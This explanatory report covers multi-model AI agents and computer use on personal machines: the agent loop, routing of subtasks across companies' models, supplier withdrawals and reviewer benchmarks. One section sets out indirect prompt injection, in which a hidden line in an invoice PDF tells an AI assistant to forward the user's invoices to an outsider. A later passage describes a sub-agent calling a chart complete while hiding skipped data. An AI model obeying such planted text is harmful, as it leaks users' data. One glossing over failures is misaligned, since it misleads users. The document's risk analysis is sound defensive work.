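# Multi-Model AI Agents and Computer Use on Personal Machines: How They Work and How Safe They Are

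## What multi-model agents and computer use are

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks rather than only answer questions. The model produces only text, so it cannot open a file or send an email by itself. Instead, it writes a request for an action, ordinary software performs the action, and the result goes back to the model for use in its next request. A chatbot that explains how to rename two hundred photos and an agent that renames them may well use the same model. They differ in their harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and limits.

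By 2026, consumer products had taken this design in two directions. A multi-model agent completes one task with language models from more than one company. For example, one company's model might plan the work while another's searches the web. In computer use, a model operates software by viewing screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard. A desktop agent, which acts on the user's own machine, can work this way or through files or typed commands. A product can have either feature without the other. Perplexity, better known for its AI search engine, sells products that have both.

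### The agent loop

Agent products run on a simple cycle that engineers call the agent loop. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026), who works at OpenAI, describes the loop in detail for Codex, the company's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt. In Codex, this contains general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the permissions in force, the current folder and, last, the user's message. The harness then sends the prompt to the model. If the model replies with a plain message to the user, the turn ends. If the reply contains a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again.

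Suppose a user types, "Find the March invoice from the roofer and draft a reply saying I will pay on Friday." The loop might run like this.

1. The harness sends the model the request and a list of tools: a file search, a file reader and a mail connector (a connector is a link that lets an agent use an outside service).
2. The model replies with a call to the file search, for names containing "invoice". The harness runs the search and returns four file names as text.
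3. The model calls the file reader on the likeliest file. The harness returns the text of the PDF, with the roofer's name, the amount and the date.
4. The date is in March, so the model calls the mail connector to look for the roofer's last message. The harness returns that message, again as text.
5. The model calls the connector once more, this time with the wording of a reply, and the harness saves it as a draft.
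6. The model writes that the draft is ready. This reply contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

Without a mail connector, the agent has to use a slower method. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, a help page for the company's agent for office work, gives the order of preference as a connector, then a browser, then the screen. To use the screen, the harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model, which replies with actions and pixel coordinates. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the manual for developers, lists 17 actions, including clicking, typing, scrolling and zooming in on small print. The model can return several in one reply, such as clicking on the message field, typing the text and taking a screenshot. The harness runs them in order and returns short acknowledgements of the first two, along with the new screenshot. If the click fails, the harness must skip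 the typing, because the text would go into whatever window was active.

Two details in that manual matter for safety. Claude, Anthropic's model, sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking, so Anthropic suggests instructing it to take a screenshot after each step. One reply can also contain a sequence of actions, so a developer who wants a person to approve the consequential ones must put the check before each action, because a check once per reply could come too late.

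An agent can get the state of a screen from sources other than screenshots. According to MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature*, Codex reads the accessibility tree, a structured description of windows and buttons that macOS provides for screen readers. The model can then work from labelled controls instead of inferring everything from pixels.

The prompt grows with every pass. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and exhaust the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle at once. Codex therefore replaces the history with a shorter version when the history passes a set length. Late in a long task, the model may be working from a condensed version of what it read at the start.

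### Agents, models and companies

A product can run many agents on one company's model, so a multi-agent product is not necessarily a multi-model one. MacRumors' *OpenAI Codex Update Adds Computer Use, Image Generation, and Memory on Mac* (2026) describes Codex agents that work in parallel on a single Mac. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Cowork*, the company's agent also breaks complex work into subtasks and coordinates parallel workstreams. Each part can go to a sub-agent, a model with its own instructions and tools. This may save time, but it does not add a second company's model, and sub-agents that are copies of one model probably share its weaknesses.

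A different arrangement gives one agent a choice of models. Researcher, the Microsoft 365 Copilot agent that writes reports from the web and a user's work documents, supports models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The user can choose a specific model, and only that model does the job.

This report calls a product a multi-model agent only when models from different companies contribute to the same task. Microsoft's Researcher can also work this way. *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* describes a setting called Critique, in which OpenAI's GPT writes a report and Claude reviews it, and another called Model Council, which gives the same question to research agents built on each model. GitHub's coding agent has a similar reviewer, a second model that criticises the first one's work before the agent uses it. *About the rubber duck agent* explains that the software picks a critic that contrasts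 with the model the user chose for the session. Perplexity's Computer divides the work more finely. *After months of quiet, Perplexity’s CEO steps into the OpenClaw moment* (Goldman, 2026) reported that it used 19 models at launch, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the orchestrator, the model that breaks a task into parts and assigns them. Aravind Srinivas, the chief executive, told Goldman that the orchestration is the product and the model is a tool.

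Researcher therefore fits two of these descriptions, depending on a menu setting. A test result for "Researcher" or "Copilot" means little unless the reader knows which setting the testers used.

### Where an agent acts

An agent can work on a cloud machine, a computer in a data centre with its own files and browser. Perplexity's Computer began this way. So did OpenAI's Dots, always-on agents that each have a cloud computer, according to The Free Press Journal's *Perplexity Launches 'Teammates', Always-On AI Agents For Work*. If such an agent deletes the wrong folder, it does so on the cloud machine and not on the user's laptop, but it can still reach any mail or calendar the user has connected.

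An agent can also work in a browser. If it uses the user's own browser, it has the user's logins. OpenAI's *Computer Use*, the documentation for Codex on the Mac, warns that websites may treat the agent's clicks and form submissions as coming from the user's account. With those logins, an agent confined to the browser could place an order or read years of mail without touching a local file.

The user's own desktop is the widest of these settings. Anthropic announced desktop control for Claude on 24 March 2026, as The Decoder's *Claude Code and Cowork now let Anthropic's AI take control* (2026) reported. OpenAI and Perplexity released their own desktop agents on 16 April. Perplexity's Personal Computer can search folders, change files and work inside Mail, Calendar and Messages, according to AppleInsider. Anthropic says its own version has "no sandbox between Claude and your applications".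 A sandbox is an enforced boundary on which files, programs and networks a process can reach.

A product can act in more than one of these places. Cowork runs code on Anthropic's servers but reaches local files and the user's browser through an app on the laptop. An agent's model may also run somewhere other than where the agent acts. MacRumors' *Perplexity's New Mac App Brings Personal Computer to Pro Users* explains that Personal Computer works on files on the Mac but sends demanding processing to Perplexity's servers. Perplexity later added a mode that starts with a local model, which runs on the user's own hardware. Voorhees's *Perplexity Computer's Local-First Approach to Agents* reports that this mode sends data to the cloud only with the user's approval. This improves privacy but doesn't protect against mistakes, since a local model with access to a folder can delete its contents just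 as a remote one can.

### Indirect prompt injection

An agent reads content that its user did not write, and some of it may come from people who mean harm. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent will read, so that the agent follows them as if the user had given them. IBM compares the agent to a new recruit whose background reading contains a hidden note ordering her to send money to a stranger. The attack is called indirect because the attacker does not type the instructions into the model directly.

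In the roofer's case, the PDF might contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI assistant to forward the user's last ten invoices to an outside address. The user sees an ordinary invoice, but the file reader extracts all the text, including the hidden line, and the harness appends it to the prompt. It stays there for later passes through the loop, including the one in which the model writes to the mail connector.

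Conventional software is protected by a separation between code and data that language models lack. A mail program can display the words "delete all files" without deleting anything, because the computer runs only the program's code, not the messages it displays. In an agent, the developer's rules, the user's request and the text of the PDF all end up in one prompt, which the software converts into a single sequence of tokens, the numbers that stand for pieces of text. OpenAI labels messages in the prompt with roles, which Bolin lists in decreasing order of priority as system, developer, user and assistant. A role indicates how much weight the content should have, but the prompt format can't enforce this, so whether the model gives it that weight depends on training.

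Many instructions in documents are legitimate and the user wants the agent to act on them, so developers can't simply tell the model to ignore them all. The roofer's invoice may well ask the customer to quote a reference number in any reply, and a good draft would include it. The model has to judge which requests fit the user's purpose, and sometimes it judges wrongly. Anthropic's developer manual says that Claude sometimes follows commands in web pages or images even when they conflict with the user's instructions. The company has trained the model to resist such commands. It also adds classifiers, programs that scan screenshots and other tool results for suspicious instructions and steer the model to check where they came from. The classifiers also rely on judging text, and Anthropic still tells developers to keep sensitive data and actions out of the model's reach.

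The harm a successful injection can do depends on the agent's tools. Anthropic distinguishes read tools, which give Claude access to content, from write tools, which let it perform actions. An agent that could send mail would have sent the invoices before the user noticed, while one that could only save drafts would leave an unexpected draft that the user could delete.

### Repeated exposure

Testers usually express the danger as an attack success rate, the share of test attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. A rate of 1% sounds reassuring, but an agent in daily use does not face a single trial. If p is the chance of failure at each exposure, the chance of getting through one exposure safely is 1 − p. If the exposures are independent, the chance of getting through all n of them is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, and so:

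P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1%, the chance passes 50% at the 69th exposure and reaches about 63% at the 100th. Cutting p to 0.1% lowers the chance over 100 exposures to about 10%, but over 1,000 exposures it is again about 63%. The same arithmetic applies to ordinary mistakes, where n is the number of tasks or steps instead of attacks.

In this formula, p is the chance that a document contains an injection and that the agent obeys it. An attack success rate covers only the second part. Because most invoices contain no injection, using that rate as p would overstate the risk. If one document in a thousand contained an injection and the agent obeyed one injection in twenty (both figures are invented), p would be 0.005%, and the risk over a hundred documents would be about 0.5%.

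Independence is the shakier assumption. Suppose that an agent always falls for 1% of malicious pages and never for the rest. The chance of at least one failure is then 63% over a hundred different pages picked at random, but only 1% over a hundred visits to the same randomly picked page, since the first visit determines the result of the others. Intermediate cases are more common. If half of all installations have a failure rate of 2% and the other half have none, the average is still 1%, but a randomly chosen user has about a 43% chance of at least one failure in 100 exposures. When failures cluster in this way, the formula overstates the risk for the typical user and understates it for the vulnerable one. It also understates the risk if an attacker learns from each failed attempt, because p then rises over time. Without assuming independence, but with the same p at each exposure, the chance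 of at least one failure can be anywhere from p to n times p (or 100%, if that is smaller). For p = 1% and n = 100, that range is 1% to 100%.

### Perplexity's releases

In February, Srinivas told Goldman that Perplexity's Computer was safer than OpenClaw, an open-source agent that typically runs on a local machine with broad access to files and passwords. He compared that approach to malware. About two weeks later, on 11 March, Perplexity announced Personal Computer, which works with the files and applications on a user's Mac (Çelebi, 2026, *Perplexity rolls out Personal Computer AI for Mac users*). The launch is consistent with his criticism if the safeguards work. MacRumors describes files created in a secure sandbox and actions that the user can audit and reverse, while AppleInsider objects that users must still trust an always-on agent with broad access.

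Later releases strengthened the isolation, as SiliconANGLE's *Perplexity launches secure sandbox to make its AI agents secure and powerful* (2026) describes. They also moved more of the computing onto the user's hardware, and SiliconANGLE's *Perplexity AI launches Portable Computer on-device AI agent* (2026) covers an early step. The newest product, Teammates, is a set of standing agents with assigned roles. They can manage one another, according to Engadget's *Perplexity's 'teammates' are the company's AI agents for daily work tasks*, and they notify the user when a decision is due.

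| Date (2026) | Release | What it added | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Computer | Cloud agent that drew on 19 models at launch | Goldman |
| 11 March | Personal Computer, announcement | Plan for an agent on the user's Mac | Çelebi |
| 16 April | Personal Computer for Mac | Release to Max subscribers and the waitlist | AppleInsider |
| May | Personal Computer, wider access | Extension to Pro and Enterprise users | MacRumors |
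| 15 July | SPACE | Sandbox platform for Computer | SiliconANGLE |
| 25 August | Portable Computer | On-device version for desktops with Nvidia chips | SiliconANGLE |
| September | Hybrid Compute | Combination of local and cloud models | Voorhees |
| 20 October | Local-first mode | Work starts on the Mac, with the cloud by permission | Voorhees |
| Autumn | Teammates | Standing agents, each with its own desktop and browser | The Free Press Journal |

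### Kinds of evidence

Most of that record is press coverage of company announcements, which shows what was on sale and when but very little about how well the products work. There are several other kinds of evidence about that, each with a typical weakness.

Controlled tests come closest to measuring p, but they cover only the attacks and tasks the testers thought of, often on models that vendors have since replaced. Usage data, which come largely from the vendors, give some idea of n and of how often people intervene, but nobody can tell from a log of approvals whether the person understood what they were approving. An incident report proves that a failure has happened outside the laboratory, but nobody knows how many sessions went without incident or how many other failures went unreported. Threat analysis uses a product's design to identify what an attacker could do, but not how often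 it happens.

The usual evidence that several models do better than one comes from benchmark comparisons. These score a model together with its harness and budget, so it is hard to tell how much of a gain comes from combining models. Product documents are the most exact source on settings, permissions and the division of work, but the seller writes them, and they describe how the product is supposed to behave.

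## How products assign parts of a task to different companies' models

Almost all public information about how these products divide work comes from product documents and launch reports. These describe how the software is meant to behave, but include no measurements of how often it picks a suitable model or how much information is lost when one model passes work to another. Perplexity's Computer is the most fully described example.

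### A coding request in Perplexity's Computer

VentureBeat, Techzine and Goldman reported much the same roles for six of the 19 models in Computer at its launch.

| Model | Company | Role at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Orchestration and coding |
| Gemini | Google | Deep research |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | Recall over long inputs, broad web search |
| Grok | xAI | Light tasks where speed matters |
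| Nano Banana | Google | Images |
| Veo 3.1 | Google | Video |

Of the three outlets, only Techzine reported that Gemini also creates sub-agents. Most of the remaining 13 models were not named, although VentureBeat reported that Perplexity also ran Chinese open-source models in its own American data centres.

Suppose a shopkeeper asks Computer for a web page that charts her weekly sales, with a logo and a short guide for her staff. Based on these descriptions, the work would go roughly like this.

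1. The orchestrator breaks the request into subtasks: compare charting libraries, write the page, draw the logo, write the guide. If the job looks expensive, Computer shows the user a plan and waits for approval, a feature that Perplexity added in May, as Zieminski (2026) reports in *Perplexity Computer in May 2026*.
2. The orchestrator creates a sub-agent for each subtask and picks a model for it. With the launch roles, Gemini would compare the libraries, Claude would write the code and Nano Banana would draw the logo. The user can also assign a subtask to a particular model herself.
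3. The sub-agents work in parallel where they can. The logo does not depend on the code, but the guide has to wait until there is a page to describe.
4. The charting library rejects the format of the sales file. Computer creates another sub-agent to solve the problem, perhaps by converting the file.
5. The orchestrator collects the results and assembles them. Perplexity's help page, *What is Computer?*, also mentions "coordination agents" that manage the handoffs between specialists.

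Claude Opus 4.6 did both the orchestration and the coding at launch, so one company's model might have handled almost all of a plain coding request. Using several companies' models would matter more for a request like the shopkeeper's, which involves research and pictures.

Step 4 is the hardest to assess from outside because neither Perplexity's help page nor the launch reports explain how the orchestrator detects that a sub-agent has failed. A failure that produces an error message, such as a rejected file, is easy to detect. But if a page loads properly and adds up the sales wrongly, there is no error message, and the orchestrator would create a new sub-agent only if something in the system checked the totals.

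Most of the good reasons to divide a long task this way apply even when all the models come from one company. In IBM's *When one AI model isn't enough*, Eugene Vinitsky of New York University points out that N agents can finish a task N times as fast as one if the task splits into parallel streams. Few tasks split so cleanly. If a four-hour job includes one hour of planning and assembly that must run in sequence, three agents sharing the other three hours of work would finish the job in two hours, instead of the 80 minutes that a perfect split would give. Vinitsky also notes that a model's performance falls as its input grows, so a sub-agent with a short, specific brief may do better than one model that carries the whole history. Niranjan Balasubramanian of Stony Brook University adds that separate roles make it easier to find where an error arose. Three copies of Claude would bring all of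 these benefits, so the case for mixing companies also depends on their models being better at different things.

### Which models can orchestrate now

The default orchestrator changed twice within 68 days of launch. Claude Opus 4.7 replaced Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 replaced Opus 4.7 on 4 May. Users could still set Opus as their orchestrator regardless of the default. Zieminski's account is inconsistent about which subscribers got the new default. It describes GPT-5.5 as standard for both Pro and Max subscriptions but later lists it among the models reserved for Max.

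Hybrid Compute, released in September, lets the user choose both the cloud model and the local one. Engadget's *Perplexity's Hybrid Compute splits sensitive tasks between cloud and local AI* gives Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as examples of the cloud models. Both are newer than any model in the May line-up.

In the local-first mode, the orchestrator runs on the Mac, which needs at least 36 gigabytes of memory. According to Engadget's *Perplexity makes it easier to run AI workflows*, the orchestrator is either Qwen 3.6, an open model from Alibaba, or PPLX Pro, Perplexity's further-trained version of it. Either can call on more than 15 frontier models (the most capable ones, which run in the cloud) if the user authorises it. The possible orchestrators therefore range from a leading commercial model to one small enough for a laptop. The difference matters because the orchestrator writes the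 instructions for all the other models, and even a capable coding model can do little to make up for instructions that leave out part of the request.

Perplexity's help page describes the sub-agents by subject, such as market research or news monitoring, and does not name any models. It therefore does not show which model now leads by default in the cloud.

### The choice of a model

Choosing a model for a subtask means weighing quality against cost. In its simplest form, the rule is to pick the model m with the highest value of

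score(m) = q(m) − λ × c(m)

where q(m) is the estimated probability that the model completes the subtask successfully, c(m) is the estimated cost in dollars, and λ (lambda) is the amount of success probability that the product will give up to save one dollar. This is an idealisation of the decision and not Perplexity's code. It still helps to show why two sensible products might send the same request to different models.

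In a hypothetical example, model A succeeds 80% of the time at $1.00 per attempt, and model B succeeds 70% of the time at $0.20.

| | Model A | Model B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with λ = 0.1 per dollar | 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 | 0.70 − 0.02 = 0.68 | A |
| Score with λ = 0.2 per dollar | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 | 0.70 − 0.04 = 0.66 | B |

The scores are equal when 0.80 − λ = 0.70 − 0.2λ, which gives λ = 0.125. If a successful result is worth V dollars to the user and a failure is worth nothing, the right λ is 1/V, so here the more expensive model is worth using only when success is worth more than $8. Someone who wants a joke for a birthday card should probably get model B, and someone with a contract to check should get model A, even if their requests are equally difficult. A product can usually estimate difficulty from the text of the request, but it has much less information about what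 the answer is worth to the user.

The estimates of q are also a weak point. At λ = 0.1, model A is ahead by only 0.02, and if its true success rate were 77% instead of 80%, the choice would be wrong. A developer who measured A's success rate on 100 tasks would get a standard error of about four percentage points, twice that margin. Thousands of trials would reduce the error, but a new frontier model came out every 17.5 days on average in 2025, according to a Perplexity count reported by VentureBeat.

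It also matters who sets λ. A company that charges a flat subscription and pays its suppliers by usage saves money by sending work to cheaper models, regardless of what the result is worth to the customer. Perplexity's incentive is harder to infer because it charges for Computer in credits, and the number varies with the complexity of the task. Manual assignment gives the customer some control. *Perplexity Computer, Going Into 2027* (Zieminski, 2026) dates the product's effort setting, with levels from Light to Ultra, to 17 September. That setting may also give the customer some control, though a setting of this kind can change how much work a model does without changing which model is used.

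### Rules, trained routers and orchestrators

The simplest way to choose a model is by a fixed rule. Optimizely's *Inference level*, a help page for the company's AI assistant, Opal, describes one. The user picks a level, from Quick up to Complex and Code, and the software looks up the corresponding model. With Anthropic's models, Quick uses Claude Haiku 4.5, while Standard, Balanced and Complex all use Claude Sonnet 4.6 with increasing amounts of thinking. The choice is predictable, and a customer who gets a poor answer knows which model produced it. But the rule doesn't take the content of the request into account, so a hard question marked Quick still goes to the small model.

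Developers can set the whole sequence of work in the same way. *Applying Anthropic Primitives at Large Enterprises* (2026) describes systems in which a designer draws a graph in advance and gives each node one subtask. Its objection is that the model can never find a route the designer did not anticipate. In the shopkeeper's case, a fixed graph would convert the sales file only if the designer had included a conversion step.

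A trained router replaces the rule with a model trained on records of earlier tasks to predict which option will handle a request best. It may do badly on requests unlike those in its records. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) reports a related experiment with a model trained to choose among 21 specialised agents to repair formal plans. The study retrained the model on seven of its eleven problem domains and compared its success there with its success on the other four. The success rate on the unfamiliar domains stayed within about five percentage points of the rate on familiar ones for one family of problems and within about eight for another. The largest drops came where the wording differed sharply from the training material. On more distant benchmarks, the model's choices were worse but still better than chance.

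That is fairly encouraging, although the study covered formal planning puzzles, and its orchestrator chose among specialised agents rather than rival companies' models. It also illustrates a general limit of routing, which is that even perfect routing does no better on a single subtask than the best model on the list. On some long problems, the trained orchestrator made the correct choice at each step and still failed, because none of the agents could bring the problem within the planning program's search budget.

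In the remaining arrangement, the orchestrator chooses a model or sub-agent as part of its own reasoning. The harness gives it descriptions of the available options, and it selects one through a tool call. This method can account for details that no rule covers, such as a user's remark that the logo is only a placeholder, but it is also the least predictable, since the same request may go to different models on different days. The orchestrator's information about each model's strengths comes from its training data and the developer's prompt. If a model was released after the orchestrator's training ended, that information comes only from the prompt, unless the orchestrator looks the model up.

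Computer probably combines these methods. Its standing roles, such as Grok for quick tasks, look like rules, while the orchestrator divides the task into subtasks. Perplexity's executives have also said that changes in which models their customers use are partly due to the company's better routing. Other products send the same question to several models, or use a stronger model only after a weaker one fails.

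### What a handover can lose

When the orchestrator delegates a subtask, it normally gives the sub-agent a brief instead of the whole conversation. This is deliberate, because a short input is part of the benefit Vinitsky describes. But the orchestrator has to decide what to include before anyone knows what will matter. If the shopkeeper mentioned early on that her sales figures must not go to any outside service, and the brief for the coding sub-agent contains only "chart the attached file", the sub-agent may well choose an online charting service. The sub-agent also condenses the result it sends back. It may report that the chart works without mentioning that it skipped two weeks with missing data, and the orchestrator will then write a guide that describes the chart as complete.

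Sub-agents built on one company's model have this problem too, but differences in format are more specific to mixed products. Each company's programming interface has its own conventions for calling tools, reporting errors and handling images. For example, one may return a tool's inputs as a string of text and another as a structured object. The harness has to translate between them, and a bug in the translation can look like a failure of the model. In *Perplexity launches Computer, wants AI to run tasks for months, not minutes*, Jacobs mentions the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to tools and data that people who combine models by hand already use. Such a standard reduces the translation work, but the orchestrator still has to choose which facts to put in the brief.

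Suppliers cause some of the loss deliberately. They often hide or encrypt a model's intermediate reasoning, so another company's model receives the conclusion without the steps that led to it.

Aaron Baughman, an engineer at IBM, expects that as models get cheaper to run, agents will exchange more messages, which will raise network costs.

The scoring rule can include these losses. Suppose model A did the previous step, and switching to model B would lower B's chance of success from 70% to 62% because the brief leaves out some information. With λ = 0.2, B's score falls from 0.66 to 0.58, below A's 0.60, so the router stays with A. A router that scores each subtask separately doesn't count this loss and will switch too often.

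Instructions tuned to one model can also stop working when a product switches to another. JetBrains' *Models* (2026), a settings page for the company's coding agent, Junie, explains that the model behind the "Default" option changes as new ones come out. Most users presumably want this, since they get improvements without following the news. But a reader who commented on Zieminski's May post about Computer's switch from Opus 4.7 to GPT-5.5 complained that a prompt that used to work quietly stops working, and nothing in the product shows that the model has changed. Perplexity had announced the switch in its changelog, but someone who had set up a weekly report in April had no particular reason to read it. This is one person's untested complaint. The reader advised pinning the model, which avoids the problem for as long as that model remains available.

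### When a supplier withdraws

A pinned model can still become unavailable. IBM's *Choosing an AI model*, part of the manual for its agent-building product, marks some models as deprecated, meaning IBM may withdraw them in a later release. If an agent depends on a withdrawn model, the software shows an error and blocks deployment.

When a supplier retires a model in this way, it usually gives warning and offers a replacement. It is more disruptive when a supplier ends its contract with a product. The clearest recent case involves Cursor, a code editor that lets programmers choose among several companies' models. Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters that SpaceX agreed in June 2026 to buy Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion in stock and completed the purchase in August. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel for a limited period after a change of ownership, and on 28 August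 it gave notice that it would. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposed 12 November as the shutoff date, 76 days after the notice, and described this as the longest notice the contract allowed. Until then Cursor could keep the OpenAI models it had but would get no new ones, including GPT-6 Astra, which was about to come out.

OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service, and it cited what it described as earlier breaches of contract by Elon Musk's companies. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) puts more emphasis on competition, since OpenAI's Codex is a rival to Cursor and the withdrawal makes control over access to models a way to compete. Both explanations could be true, and neither concerns how well the models worked. According to IDC, developers can still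 connect supported OpenAI models to Cursor with their own API keys, which are the credentials for an OpenAI account.

The loss in such a case depends on how good the next-best model is. In the example above with λ = 0.1, removing model A lowers the best available score from 0.70 to 0.68, a small loss if B can take over without new prompts and another round of testing. A multi-model product therefore has more suppliers that might leave, but it depends less on each of them. A product built on its owner's models, such as Codex, doesn't face this risk, though its users depend on one company for both the product and its models.

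Srinivas told Goldman that he was not worried about suppliers limiting Perplexity's access. He said that Anthropic and Google had sent congratulations on the launch of Computer, that model makers benefit when their systems are part of larger workflows, and that Perplexity would adapt if anything changed. VentureBeat was less sure that the goodwill would last. So far, relations with OpenAI look friendly. Seventeen days after the notice to Cursor, OpenAI published *Perplexity trusts GPT-6 Astra with end-to-end systems*, a customer story about Perplexity's use of the model that Cursor would not get. The story covers work inside Perplexity, so it does not show that Astra is part of Computer.

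Perplexity can also partly fall back on open models that it can run itself, because no supplier can switch off a copy already on Perplexity's machines or the user's Mac. The results would probably be somewhat worse. Jon Staff, who runs the company's Mac products, told Engadget that work done entirely by frontier models would almost always be better than work split with a local model.

### The argument about specialisation

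Perplexity's commercial case for Computer is that models are specialising, so no single company's model can do everything well. Its main evidence is usage data. Executives said at a press briefing that VentureBeat attended that two models handled more than 90% of enterprise tasks on the platform in January 2025, and that by December no model handled more than 25%. Srinivas told Goldman that over half of the company's enterprise users choose several models in one working day.

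These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Perplexity's executives acknowledged that the company's own routing produced some of the shift, so the figures partly reflect its own decisions. Use would likely also be spread evenly if the leading models were interchangeable, because users would have no strong reason to stay with any of them.

*Perplexity's new Computer is another bet that users need many AI models*, which appears to be a repost of a news article, reports that in December 2025 requests for visual output went most often to Gemini Flash, software engineering to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and medical research to GPT-5.1. Specialisation could explain this pattern, but so could reputation, if programmers pick Claude because other programmers do. One executive at the briefing called Claude Opus 4.6 "a terrible writer" while praising its code, but VentureBeat's report includes no test results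 to support that judgement.

Critics point out that Perplexity has a commercial interest in combining models. It builds on other companies' frontier models and has none of its own, so it needs customers to believe that the best product uses several. The Decoder's *Perplexity Computer bundles rival AI models into one agentic workflow system* calls this argument convenient for such a company but rightly adds that this does not make it wrong. The same suspicion applies to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which would all like customers to believe that one family of models is enough.

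Single-vendor companies have a technical argument for their approach. *Applying Anthropic Primitives at Large Enterprises* describes a design in which one model runs the whole agent loop, with no division of labour fixed in advance. A company that makes both the model and the harness can train the model on the exact tools and formats it will use, and it avoids errors in translating between different companies' systems. IDC expects the market for coding agents to move towards this kind of integration. The advantage is smaller for products such as Cowork, which also split complex work into parts and hand them over, though only between models from one company.

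In February, Perplexity presented Claude as the natural orchestrator for Computer, but by May it had given that job to an OpenAI model. If the leading model for a role can change within ten weeks, "specialist" may be too strong a word for any of these models. Frequent changes are still a reason to want a product that can switch suppliers, but they also mean that users will more often find that a prompt they wrote for one model now runs on another.

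## Whether combining models improves coding and research

Companies that sell multi-model agents produced many of the benchmark scores used to argue for combining different companies' models. Running two models costs more than running one, and a single model might improve just as much if the same budget went to second attempts. When the second model acts as a reviewer, a fresh copy of the first might catch the same mistakes. A good test of mixing would therefore hold spending equal and include a reviewer from the same model family, but the sellers' headline comparisons do neither.

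### What a reviewer can add

Suppose an author model solves 60 of 100 tasks and a reviewer model then checks all 100 results. The reviewer catches 20 of the 40 errors, and the author repairs 10 of those. The reviewer also wrongly flags 6 correct results, and the author breaks 2 of them while trying to fix them. That leaves 68 correct results. If the two models share blind spots and the reviewer catches only 8 of the 40 errors, the author repairs 4, still breaks 2, and ends with 62.

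In general, if the author starts with a share a of correct results, the final share is

a + (1 − a) × c × r − a × f × b

where c is the share of errors the reviewer catches, r is the share of caught errors the author repairs, f is the share of correct results the reviewer wrongly flags, and b is the share of those the author then breaks. In the example, f is 10% and b is one third. The table adds two cases with invented numbers.

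| Case | Repaired | Broken | Total of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer catches 50% of errors | 10 | 2 | 68 |
| Copy of the author reviews, catches 40% | 8 | 2 | 66 |
| Shared blind spots, reviewer catches 20% | 4 | 2 | 62 |
| Author solves 90 alone, reviewer catches 50% | 2.5 | 3 | 89.5 |

In the second row, using a copy of the author as the reviewer gains 6 of the 8 points gained with the other company's model, so mixing adds only 2. A seller who compares only "author alone" with "author plus the other company's reviewer" would credit all 8 to mixing. The last row shows why old results may not apply to newer models. A strong author makes few errors for a reviewer to catch and gives many correct answers that a reviewer could spoil, so a reviewer that helped last year's model can harm this year's unless it also raises fewer false alarms.

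### GitHub's Rubber Duck

Rubber Duck is the reviewer in Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent for the command line. GitHub instructs the main agent to consult it after planning a substantial change, partway through complex work, after writing tests, and when the agent keeps failing. The agent usually skips it for small edits. The user can also request a review at any time. The reviewer can read the code but cannot edit files or run commands that change anything. It returns a list of problems, sorted by severity, with a suggested fix for each. The main agent then decides how to respond, so the share of mistakes that get fixed depends on the model that made them.

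GitHub tested the feature on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of large coding problems from open-source projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.4 as its reviewer closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet and Anthropic's larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, each working alone. The pair scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone on problems that spanned at least three files and would normally take 70 or more steps, and 4.8% higher on the hardest problems.

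GitHub's announcement does not give the scores behind the 74.7%, but the other figures suggest that the gap was small. GitHub says the reviewer tends to help more on difficult problems, so the gain over the whole benchmark was presumably below 3.8 points. If a gain of 3.8 points had closed 74.7% of the gap, the gap would have been 5.1 points, so the real one was probably smaller. With a gap this small, a slight error in the scores changes the percentage a lot. If Opus led by 4 points and the reviewer added 3, an error of one point in the gain would change the figure from 75% to 50% or 100%. Scores from other testers would not establish the size of the gap because they depend on the harness. For example, in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety tested every model in one uniform setup, which is not Copilot's.

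The way GitHub selected the hardest problems may also have inflated the 4.8% figure. GitHub says it identified them "across three trials". If it picked the problems on which Sonnet did worst in those same trials, some of Sonnet's failures would have been bad luck, and almost any second run would have looked better.

The announcement also omits GPT-5.4's score when working alone. If GPT-5.4 solves more of these problems than Sonnet does, a developer might do better to have it write the code. GitHub argues that a model reviewing its own work has the same blind spots as when it wrote it. This is plausible, but the reported comparison doesn't include a second Sonnet or Opus as the reviewer, so it can't show how much using a different company's model contributed.

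The cost of these reviews is also unknown. GitHub acknowledges in its documentation that each review adds delay and model usage, and suggests that catching problems early can save both overall, but gives no figures. Sending a random three-quarters of the tasks to Opus and the rest to Sonnet would also close about 75% of the gap, so on this benchmark Rubber Duck is worth using if Sonnet plus the reviews costs less than that mixture.

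GitHub's examples of what the reviewer caught are more persuasive than the percentages in that they include bugs an orchestrator would miss if it waited for error messages. In one example, a proposed scheduler would have started and exited immediately without running any jobs. In another, a loop overwrote the same entry on each pass, which dropped three of four categories from every search without producing an error. However, GitHub chose these examples and does not report how often the reviewer raised a false alarm.

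The tested pair is also no longer the newest. GitHub has since made GPT-5.5 available as the reviewer for Claude sessions and added a Claude reviewer for GPT sessions.

### Broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro

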